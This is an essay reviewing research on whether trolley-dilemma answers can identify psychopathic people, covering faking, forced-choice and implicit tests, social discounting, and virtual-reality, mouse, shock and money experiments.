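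Brain scans are far more expensive and no more dependable. Glenn and colleagues linked psychopathy to lower amygdala activity during emotional dilemmas. Sackris cites a 2016 study by Fede and colleagues that found no unusual amygdala activity in psychopaths judging words for acts such as stealing, although they were more likely than others to call wrong acts "not wrong". A 2022 meta-analysis of 25 imaging studies found no reduction in amygdala activity, but an earlier meta-analysis that shared 16 publications with it did. A scan can't be used to check one person's answer if meta-analyses of many of the same studies disagree about how psychopathic brains respond.

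### Forced choice

The best-developed remedy comes from research on the moral/conventional task, which tests whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised it in the 1970s to study children. According to *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experimenter describes a misdeed and asks whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or time. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking without raising a hand would not.

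When Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders in 1995, he expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as mere conventions, which an authority can waive. Instead, they treated conventions like moral rules and condemned breaches of them too harshly. Blair thought the men were trying to seem reformed to improve their chances of release, in which case their excessive harshness revealed that they were faking.

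Sackris points out that the result is fragile because only six of the ten psychopaths failed to make the distinction. There are also possible explanations other than faking. Psychopaths may really see all rules as moral ones, or the men may have struggled with the hypothetical question. The Stanford entry describes an experiment by Edward Royzman and colleagues in which people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it.

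In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl redesigned the task so that offenders couldn't score well by calling everything wrong. They gave offenders a list of misdeeds and told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules. Someone who put every misdeed in that category would get 50% right, about what guessing would get. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list on this task.

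The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013) that the redesign changed what the task measures, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that psychopaths know which acts are wrong. Blair had asked the men what they themselves thought. In the new version, they had to say what normal people would think, which someone can do without sharing the view, as an anthropologist can describe a culture's morals without believing in them. Telling the men how many items belonged in each category also made the task easier. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, and that men with higher scores on the emotional items of the PCL-R did somewhat worse. He predicts that psychopaths with no reason to impress anyone would deny that some moral rules bind them. The forced-choice version can't test this prediction because the men don't say whether they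 think the rules bind them.

Other versions of the task have produced mixed results. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, compared 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low ones. Levy reports that the high scorers could tell moral from conventional misdeeds but did not reliably recognise that moral rules hold whatever an authority says. Sackris overstates the case when he writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. One of the failures he lists, Cima and colleagues' study, used sacrificial dilemmas, and the Stanford entry reports that Blair found a similar pattern in children with psychopathic tendencies.

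A tester could adapt forced choice to trolley dilemmas in two ways, but each has a serious drawback. One is to present 14 sacrifices, say that most people rejected seven of them, and ask which seven. Respondents could no longer fake the test by refusing everything, but a callous person who knows what other people think would pass. The other is to ask respondents to pick the seven sacrifices they would be most willing to make. Everyone would then accept the same number, which removes the difference that made the dilemmas a possible test.

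Only the choice of stories would remain. Bartels and Pizarro's data suggest that this might contain some information, because psychopathy was more strongly linked to the stories in which the respondent's own life was at stake, but nobody has shown that it would be enough. The CNI model's stories in which acting saves a life offer weaker protection against faking, because a respondent who refuses to act looks bad in them.

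### Implicit association tests

An implicit association test times simple sorting decisions to measure an attitude that people may not admit to. In a version about violence, a person might sort words by pressing one of two keys. Violent words share a key with unpleasant words in one round and with pleasant words in the other. Someone who finds violence repellent should be faster in the first round, and the score is the difference in speed between the two rounds.

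In *Forensic psychology*, Gray, MacCulloch and colleagues (2003) adapted the test from research on concealed prejudice because psychopathic murderers are good at lying and at faking emotions they lack. They found that these men had abnormal associations with violence. In *Implicit affective associations to violence in psychopathic murderers*, Snowden, Gray and colleagues (2004) compared murderers with other offenders and found that murderers with high psychopathy scores associated violence less strongly with unpleasant things.

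This method makes faking harder because respondents never state an opinion that they could misstate, but a person who knows how the scoring works can still deliberately slow down in one round. The findings also concern men who had killed, so they may not apply to callous people who never have. More recently, Pink, Snowden and Gray (2023), in *The implicit measurement of psychopathy*, applied the method to psychopathic traits themselves, a more natural target for a screening test.

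A tester who adopted a sorting task about violence would have little reason to keep the trolley dilemmas. The dilemmas are supposed to reveal a weak aversion to harming people, and the sorting task tests for that aversion more directly, without involving anyone's views on whether five lives outweigh one.

### Social discounting

Another replacement is to ask people to share money. Most people would give up more for a close friend than for a stranger, and social discounting is the rate at which this generosity falls as the other person becomes more distant. Nero, Dressel and colleagues measured this rate in 288 adults with very high scores on a psychopathy questionnaire and 427 controls (*Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, 2025).

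Participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them at number 1 to a stranger at number 100, and named real people at seven positions. For each person, they chose nine times between keeping a sum that ranged from $155 down to $75 and splitting $150 equally. The sum at which participants switched from keeping to sharing showed how much they would give up for that person, from nothing to $80.

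The researchers fitted the curve v = V₀ / (1 + kN) to each person's answers. N is the other person's position on the list, v is the amount given up for that person, V₀ is the curve's starting value, and k is the rate at which generosity falls. The next table uses this formula with the average rates from the supplement to an earlier preprint, *Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample*.

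| Position on the list | Typical control gives up | Typical high-psychopathy volunteer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $76 | $50 |
| 10 | $52 | $19 |
| 50 | $20 | $5 |
| 100 (a stranger) | $11 | $2 |

In dollars, the gap is largest for friends and acquaintances. Neither group gives much to strangers. Of the three traits on the questionnaire (boldness, meanness and disinhibition), only meanness independently predicted steeper discounting.

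The difference between the groups was large, at 0.91 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen high-psychopathy volunteer would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 74% of the time. That 74% is equivalent to the area under a ROC curve. Nero and colleagues also report an "AUC", but theirs is the area under the discounting curve, a measure of one person's overall generosity from about 0 to 1. It averaged .38 for controls and .17 for the high-psychopathy group. (The preprint's supplement gives the high-psychopathy group as 278 people. The published figure of 288 includes ten whom the researchers had recruited as controls but who scored above the cutoff.)

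The money in the task was hypothetical, and participants received $15 for completing the survey whatever they chose. Nero and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which hypothetical rewards produced the same discounting patterns as real ones, and they know of no evidence that psychopathic people differ in this respect. None of this shows whether people can fake the task. The participants had little reason to hide anything, because they had volunteered for research after taking a psychopathy questionnaire on the Psychopathy Is website and were guaranteed confidentiality. Although the task doesn't require a moral judgment, sharing obviously looks better than keeping, so a job applicant could choose to share every time.

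Psychopathic people may be quite willing to fake their answers when it benefits them. Osumi and Ohira (2017), in *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, cite earlier evidence that people with psychopathic traits but no diagnosis adapt strategically to cues when dealing with others. They tested whether the possibility of punishment changed how 348 students with different levels of these traits shared money.

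*Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* reports less encouraging results. In this study, 35 German prisoners with PCL-R scores divided imaginary money with an anonymous person, and their generosity had no detectable link with psychopathy. The sample was small and included few high scorers. The choice of recipient may also matter, since nearly everybody in Nero's study gave little to strangers.

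Social discounting would also be a weaker screening test than the gap between the groups suggests. Nero and colleagues report a correlation of .43 between psychopathy and discounting in their results section, but .35 in their discussion. The .43 is inflated because they deliberately recruited hundreds of people from the top 5% of the questionnaire's range. Psychopathy scores had a standard deviation of 37.6 in the whole sample but only 19.9 among the controls. If discounting rises with psychopathy at the same rate across the whole range of scores, the .43 would fall to about .25 in a population as varied as the controls.

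In the example of 10,000 adults, if a test with that correlation flagged the top 10%, it would find about 26 of the 100 psychopathic people, compared with 19 for the dilemmas at their average correlation. Even if nobody faked, about 2.6% of the people it flagged would be psychopathic.

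## Whether stated answers match real behaviour

Making answers harder to fake would give a tester more honest ones, but people can still be wrong about what they would do. Hardly anyone has had to choose between one death and five, so somebody who says she would never push a man off a footbridge to save five others is guessing. A trolley test is useful only if such guesses correspond to how people behave. Psychologists have checked this by putting people on virtual footbridges and by giving them decisions that affect mice, strangers' money or people waiting for an electric shock.

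### Judging an act and choosing to do it

A person can think an act wrong and still expect to do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, French students considered ten dilemmas and answered whether they would make the sacrifice and whether it was acceptable. Psychopathic traits were associated with saying "I would" but not with calling the act acceptable. The callous and manipulative traits accounted for the link. Students who scored ten points higher on that part of the questionnaire, nearly two standard deviations, had about 1.5 times the odds of saying "I would". Their odds of saying "it is acceptable" were only about 1.1 times as high, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

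If this is right, a tester who asks whether the push is wrong will learn almost nothing about psychopathic traits, and should instead ask what the person would do. But the evidence is thin. Of the 102 students, 91 were women, and the link between the total psychopathy score and the "would you" answers only just reached significance (p = .048). The researchers also analysed the two questions separately. Finding a significant link for one question but not the other doesn't establish that the links differ, because one may just reach significance while the other just misses it.

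The paper offers the distinction as a reason earlier studies disagreed. The distinction can't explain all of the disagreement, because in Glenn and colleagues' study, website visitors judged whether a sacrifice was morally appropriate, and their answers were still linked to psychopathy.

Another part of the same experiment gives better evidence that the two questions measure different things. In five of the ten stories, the person who would die was a relative of the student, such as a cousin working on the side track. This cut the odds that students said they would make the sacrifice by about two thirds, but made almost no difference to whether they judged it acceptable. Students apparently thought that the same rules apply to relatives and strangers, but expected to break them for a relative. Psychopathic traits did not change how much the family tie mattered.

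Saying "I would" is still only a statement. To get closer to conduct, researchers have to make people do something.

### Footbridges in virtual reality

*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) recreated the footbridge dilemma in virtual reality. Participants wore a headset and stood behind a large virtual person while a train approached five people on the track, who began to shout for help. A voice told participants that they could push the large person to derail the train, and that it was their choice. They had ten seconds to push the person with a joystick or do nothing. Other participants read the footbridge story and answered questions about it.

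In the first study, 14 of the 20 students who wore the headset pushed, while only 2 of the 20 who read the story said they would. A second study with 60 members of the public gave nearly the same result. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers and found that people generally tended to choose sacrifice in virtual reality. The table shows the footbridge experiments in their review that compared a headset with a written version.

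| Experiment | Pushed in virtual reality | Accepted the push in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, students | 70% | 10% |
| Francis and colleagues, general public | 63% | 10% |
| Experiment on alcohol, sober group | 75% | 25% |
| Experiment on people's reasons | 43% | 31% |
| Experiment comparing a push with a gesture (push version) | 53% | 18% |

In every experiment, participants pushed more often in virtual reality than in written dilemmas, though the size of the gap varies a lot. Researchers have ruled out some simple explanations. Francis and colleagues had another 40 students answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. People who played more video games were not significantly more likely to push. It is harder to rule out the influence of the voice, which tells participants to act now if they are going to act. Some may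 have taken this as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

A popular theory is that seeing the five victims makes doing nothing feel worse. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a test of this theory in which making the victims' deaths more vivid did not change how often people pushed. The gap between stated answers and behaviour may also be specific to this kind of dilemma. In one pair of experiments, the headset made little difference in driving dilemmas, where people chose which of two groups to hit.

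About half of ordinary people or more push in virtual-reality versions of the footbridge dilemma, which is a problem for a psychopathy test whatever the explanation. If people's real behaviour is closer to what they do in virtual reality than to their questionnaire answers, pushing would be normal behaviour.

The experiments also give little support to the idea that psychopathic people are more likely to push. Among the 20 students in the first headset group, each extra point for callous traits on a psychopathy questionnaire multiplied the odds of pushing by 1.23, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.53) just included 1, which would mean no effect. Among the 30 members of the public in the second headset group, there was no link. That group also scored higher for callous traits than the people who read the story (37.1 against 30.6), a difference that random allocation should almost never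 produce. The researchers did not explain the difference, and it makes the second study's comparison between headset and text less trustworthy.

### How hard people push

*Simulating Moral Actions* (Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, 2017) added the physical effort that is missing when participants use a joystick. In the first experiment, 20 students read dilemmas while holding the handle of a robotic arm. They pushed the handle into a simulated soft object that resisted them to carry out the harm, or pulled it back to refuse. All 15 dilemmas required bodily force. The researchers rewrote some stories to ensure this, for example by having a soldier kill a wounded comrade with a knife instead of a gun.

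The students with the robotic arm carried out 54% of the sacrifices. Another 20 students, who answered on a keyboard, said they would carry out 41%. Psychopathic traits did not predict how many sacrifices people made in either group, but they did predict how hard people pushed. The researchers calculated the power of each push (force multiplied by speed) and compared it with the same person's pushes in harmless stories. Among the 20 students who used the arm, power had a correlation of .51 with callous traits and −.55 with honesty and humility.

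The researchers suggested that the power of a push might show motives that the choice alone does not. Two people may both push the man to save five others, but one of them may push harder than the task requires. With only 20 people, however, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .51 runs from about .09 to .78, so the true correlation could be very small. One student's pushes were far more powerful than anyone else's, and a method less sensitive to outliers gave a correlation of .45. The researchers called their conclusion tentative.

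In a second experiment, the researchers made a sculpture of a large person's back out of foam and silicone, heated it to feel like a body, and placed it where the virtual person appeared to stand. Of 25 visitors to a public event, 56% pushed it hard enough to make it fall. The researchers could not measure personality in this setting, so the experiment did not test the link between psychopathy and force, which is based on the 20 students.

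The 2017 paper describes the 2016 experiments as showing that psychopathy predicted pushing in virtual reality, but the first found only a borderline link and the second found none. Later readers could easily think the evidence is stronger than it is. A test based on force would also need a robotic arm, harmless stories for comparison and norms for how hard people push. Participants would still know that nobody will die, however realistic the sculpture feels.

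### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students at Ghent University a choice that seemed to have real victims. Each student entered a laboratory alone and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, whatever the student did, and a second experimenter explained this immediately afterwards.

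A group of 208 students filled in personality questionnaires and rated ten written dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, 15 failed to turn up and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, so 192 made the real decision in the mouse dilemma. Another 83 students only imagined the dilemma. A published commentary wrongly describes the 208 as having gone on to either the real or the imaginary version.

Of the students who faced the mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined it. People were more willing to make the sacrifice than to say they would, as on the virtual footbridge. Answers to the written dilemmas predicted the choices of students who imagined the mice, but not of those who faced them.

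Callousness, a psychopathic trait, had a correlation of .24 with approval of the written sacrifices, which is typical of student studies. It had no detectable relationship with pressing the button, and neither did empathy or how much students enjoyed thinking things through. If this result is right, the popular test depends on a link between psychopathy and sacrificial answers that doesn't extend to real behaviour.

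Students whose written answers favoured sacrifices pressed the button faster and felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision. The dilemmas may therefore be better at measuring how much a sacrifice bothers people than at predicting whether they will make one.

The null result is less decisive because only about 31 students refused to press the button, which makes it hard to find what distinguishes refusers. The researchers later calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a link equivalent to a correlation of about .15. That is close to the average link between psychopathy and sacrificial answers, so the study could have missed a slightly weaker link.

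Students also doubted that the shocks were real. On a scale from 0% (certain that the mice would get a shock) to 100% (certain that they would not), the average answer was 55%. Bostyn and colleagues anticipated this worry, noting that only 12 students were completely certain the mice were safe, that most felt very uncomfortable, and that excluding the sceptics did not change the results. Those are reasonable answers, but a person who half believes in a shock may not choose as she would if she were sure.

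None of the traits that Bostyn and colleagues measured predicted whether students pressed the button. This counts against callousness as the motive but doesn't identify another one, so it isn't enough to support their conclusion that the students who pressed it acted out of genuine concern for the greater good.

### The debate over the mice

The journal published four commentaries, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to all of them in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* The written dilemmas had significantly predicted the imaginary decision but not the real one. In the first commentary, Evans and Brandt pointed out that this doesn't establish a difference between the two, an objection that also applies to the study of French students. When Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

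Bostyn and Roets accepted this, but said that the study was far too small for such a test to be conclusive. They added that the 192 students alone gave a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imaginary version. So the written dilemmas probably predicted real decisions less well than imaginary ones, though a weak link remains possible.

Other critics found signs of a link between the students' stated answers and their real behaviour. The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately, and the critics subtracted one rating from the other to measure which option each student preferred. The link between this measure and the real decision fell just short of statistical significance, with a p-value between .06 and .08 depending on the method. Bostyn and Roets objected that the two ratings did not vary equally and that subtracting them throws information away. But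 a student choosing between two options presumably picks the one she prefers, so the critics' measure seems a fair guide to what the dilemmas can predict. On either measure, the link is too weak to be much use for judging one person.

Greene, the leading theorist of trolley dilemmas, was among the critics, and his broader argument matters more for a psychopathy test than the statistics do. As Bostyn and Roets summarise it, trolley dilemmas are for studying processes within people, such as why the same person accepts flipping the switch but rejects pushing someone, and not necessarily differences between people. Bostyn and Roets replied that differences between people are also worth studying and can help explain the processes.

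Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, defended written dilemmas on different grounds. They argued that most people never face a trolley-like choice but constantly judge others who do. Written dilemmas show what people think their community's rules are, and whom they will trust or avoid. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't help anyone predict a colleague's behaviour from the answers.

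Another complaint was about deception. Psychologists often mislead participants, while experimental economists mostly refuse to, partly because participants who expect lies stop believing what they are told. Bostyn and Roets answered that people's doubts depend on how believable a set-up is, so the students would have been just as sceptical when they chose if the machine had really shocked the mice after 20 seconds.

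Bostyn and colleagues published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025. Dickinson (2026) describes the results of this line of work as mixed in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*.

### Shocks to people

One objection to the mouse study is that its victims were not people. In 2018 Bostyn and colleagues ruled out a real dilemma with human victims because the victims would have to consent, and would then no longer be the innocent bystanders of the trolley story. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless used volunteers as victims. Across two studies, 794 participants decided whether two people would get a painful electric shock or a third person would get it instead. The three were working with the researchers, and the shocks were real but safe.

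Bostyn describes the procedure for general readers in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Two weeks before coming to the laboratory, participants answered a set of written dilemmas. One was a version of the trolley story, and another asked whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. In the laboratory, they could do nothing, or they could walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder. The researchers varied how close participants had to get to the third person, and whether the people at risk were men or women. Neither made a significant difference.

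This time the written answers did predict conduct, but not strongly. The link was moderate according to the published paper and "only very modest" according to Bostyn's own article. If the true link is weak, this result is compatible with the mouse study, since a study with 794 people can detect a link that one with 192 would miss. The mouse study's stronger claim that hypothetical answers have little predictive value now looks somewhat overstated.

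Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. (*Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier preprint with 438 participants, reported 35%.) Bostyn writes that a person's first decision did not help predict the second. Two thirds of people can still repeat their choice in that case if most people favour the same option. If 79% choose one option each time, and the two choices are unrelated, about a third will switch (2 × .79 × .21 = .33).

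The behaviour that a test is supposed to predict changed within a single session, which limits how well any set of questions can predict it. However, the second round was not an exact repeat, because by then someone had already suffered. A person who switched may have followed the same principle of fairness both times, but taken that earlier suffering into account in the second round.

The participants' reasons support this reading. Some talked about reducing the total harm or refusing to hurt anyone. Others said that the two people at least had each other, or that fate had decided where everybody sat and they did not want to be responsible for changing it. A tester who scored these decisions as callous or caring would get many of them wrong, because concern for the victims' feelings can lead to either choice. One person might leave the two to be shocked because they can comfort each other,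 while another might spare them so that fewer people are in pain.

### Money on the tracks

Researchers can more easily give a dilemma real consequences by using money. In a 2014 experiment by Natalie Gold and colleagues, five children at an orphanage in Uganda would each lose a donated meal unless participants clicked a switch, which took a meal from one other child instead. In the real version, 80% of British participants clicked the switch, compared with 91% who said they would in an imaginary version. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 49% and 73%.

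People were less willing to make the sacrifice than to say they would, which is the reverse of the mouse study. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the kind of harm explains the difference. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children were better off whatever participants did, and they were on another continent. The direction of the gap between words and conduct depends on the situation, so a tester can't correct for it by assuming that everybody is a bit more willing in reality. *Beyond physical harm* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2019) looks at how written answers and callous traits relate to decisions in a monetary version of the trolley dilemma.

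Dickinson's 2026 experiment is the most useful of these for judging a psychopathy test because it measured dark traits, hypothetical answers and real choices in the same people. He recruited 301 British and American adults who had taken his survey four to five years earlier. That survey had found no link between dark traits and switch-type sacrifices. About 80% of the recruits came from the top or bottom quarter for dark traits relative to light ones, and choosing people from the extremes makes a link easier to find.

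Each participant had a $1 bonus at stake. In 15 scenarios, participants saw a trolley heading towards bags of money, each representing another participant's bonus, and a lever that would divert the trolley onto a side track with a different number of bags. Each track held zero, one, three or five bags. Dickinson then formed groups at random, picked one scenario to count, and made one member's decision binding on the others. That decision did not affect the decision-maker's own bonus.

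Because the numbers varied, Dickinson could separate sacrifice from plain harm. He calls it an immoral omission to let the trolley destroy five bonuses when pulling the lever would destroy only one. An immoral commission is pulling the lever to destroy five bonuses instead of one, and a looser definition also includes pulling it when the numbers are equal. He counted people as utilitarian if they destroyed as few bonuses as possible in every scenario where the numbers differed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each factor changed the probability of each kind of conduct. The dark traits column gives the change for each extra point on a five-point scale that averages psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism.

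| Conduct with real bonuses | Similar answers 4–5 years earlier | Dark traits | Each extra point for cognitive reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral omission at least once | +18 | −5 | −1 |
| Immoral commission at least once (strict definition) | No reliable link | No reliable link | −2 |
| Immoral commission at least once (loose definition) | +13 (borderline) | No reliable link | −6 |
| Utilitarian in all scenarios with unequal numbers | +13 | No reliable link | +3 |
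| Utilitarian in all scenarios that required a sacrifice | +7 (borderline) | +8 | +3 |

The results in the first column are impressive given how much time had passed. People who had once let imaginary workers die for no reason were more likely to let strangers lose their bonuses. Dickinson used one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily but are legitimate here because he registered the direction of his predictions in advance.

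Dark traits mostly did not predict immoral conduct. The one clear exception was the opposite of what would be expected, as people with stronger dark traits were less likely to commit an immoral omission. This finding rests on only about 14 people who committed one, roughly four of the 154 in the half of the sample with stronger dark traits and ten of the 147 in the other half.

The +8 in the last row means that people with stronger dark traits were somewhat more likely to make every worthwhile sacrifice, which resembles what Bartels and Pizarro found among students. Dickinson treats this as limited support, and in a simpler comparison the difference was only borderline (90% against 83%, p = .06). But the result helps a psychopathy test less than it seems to, because the behaviour it measures is protecting as many strangers' bonuses as possible, which gives other people little reason to worry.

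### What the payoff game means for a test

Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer before giving it, was the most dependable predictor in Dickinson's study. In the earlier survey, his participants had answered six short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, a standard measure of this tendency. People who scored higher were less likely to cause pointless losses and more likely to keep losses down, which suggests that some of the "immoral" choices were mistakes. Someone who clicks through 15 similar pictures without counting the bags will sooner or later pull the lever the wrong way, and a test that treated this as a sign of malice would mistake carelessness for malice.

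Dickinson had earlier found that dark traits were associated with some immoral hypothetical answers in these same people. Those answers were associated with immoral conduct, but dark traits were not. He suggests that something other than personality connects the answers to the conduct, most likely cognitive reflection. Reflection can't fully explain the connection, because people who scored higher on it were less likely to be utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas but more likely to be so with real money.

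Weak correlations also make the contradiction less surprising. Across studies, psychopathy has an average correlation of .16 with sacrificial answers. If those answers have a correlation of .3 with a real decision, and psychopathy affects the decision only through whatever the answers measure, its own correlation with the decision will be .16 × .3, or about .05. A researcher would need more than 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that. Even good evidence that trolley answers predict conduct therefore doesn't show that they identify psychopathic people by their conduct.

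The null result for dark traits has limits of its own. The questionnaires were short, participants had filled them in years before, and very few of the participants can have been psychopaths in the clinical sense. The stakes were also tiny. Losing a $1 bonus is a disappointment at most, and a callous person and a kind one might treat it much the same way, since there is so little harm to feel bad about. Dickinson says that researchers should repeat the experiment with larger sums. (The pictures also mislabelled the bags as worth $5 each, though the instructions gave the right amount throughout.)

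Even with higher stakes, the decision-maker would have had nothing to gain. Their own dollar was safe whatever they chose, so a selfish person had no reason to hurt anybody. The mouse and shock experiments also test whether people will harm one to spare others when they have no personal interest in the outcome, so even a very ruthless person might have no reason to choose differently from everybody else.

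### Which behaviour a test should predict

Psychopathic people rarely harm others in order to save somebody. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists the misconduct that clinicians associate with them: taking advantage of people, lying, cheating and abandoning relationships. So even if trolley answers perfectly predicted who would shock one mouse to spare five, an employer or a date would learn little from them about this kind of misconduct. Most of the students chose to shock the one mouse, and many people would think better of them for it.

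A more relevant experiment would let people profit from somebody else's pain. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Oriel FeldmanHall and others that did this and found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money in a real situation than in an imaginary version of it. If people underestimate their own greed in this way, a hypothetical question about hurting someone for money would also be a poor guide to behaviour, though it would be more relevant to psychopathy than a trolley dilemma. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving simulation in which people could save pedestrians by sacrificing themselves, and those with fewer psychopathic traits were more likely to do so. The simulation had only 20 participants, but it tested their willingness to give something up for other people, which is closer to what psychopaths are supposed to lack.

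The best evidence that trolley answers predict real behaviour comes from an experiment Dickinson and David Masclet published in 2019, in which answers to hypothetical trolley dilemmas predicted antisocial choices in a different task with real money at stake. Like Dickinson's later work, the experiment varied the number of people on each track, so that pulling the lever would sometimes do no good. If any trolley question can help identify people who will hurt others, it is probably one where pulling the lever kills at least as many people as it saves, rather than the footbridge dilemma.

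A psychopathy test should predict how people behave outside the laboratory. To find out whether trolley answers do this, researchers would give people both the dilemmas and a standard psychopathy measure, then follow them for a year or more and record violence, fraud, broken agreements and reports from people close to them. The dilemmas would be useful only if adding them improved on the predictions from the standard measure alone.
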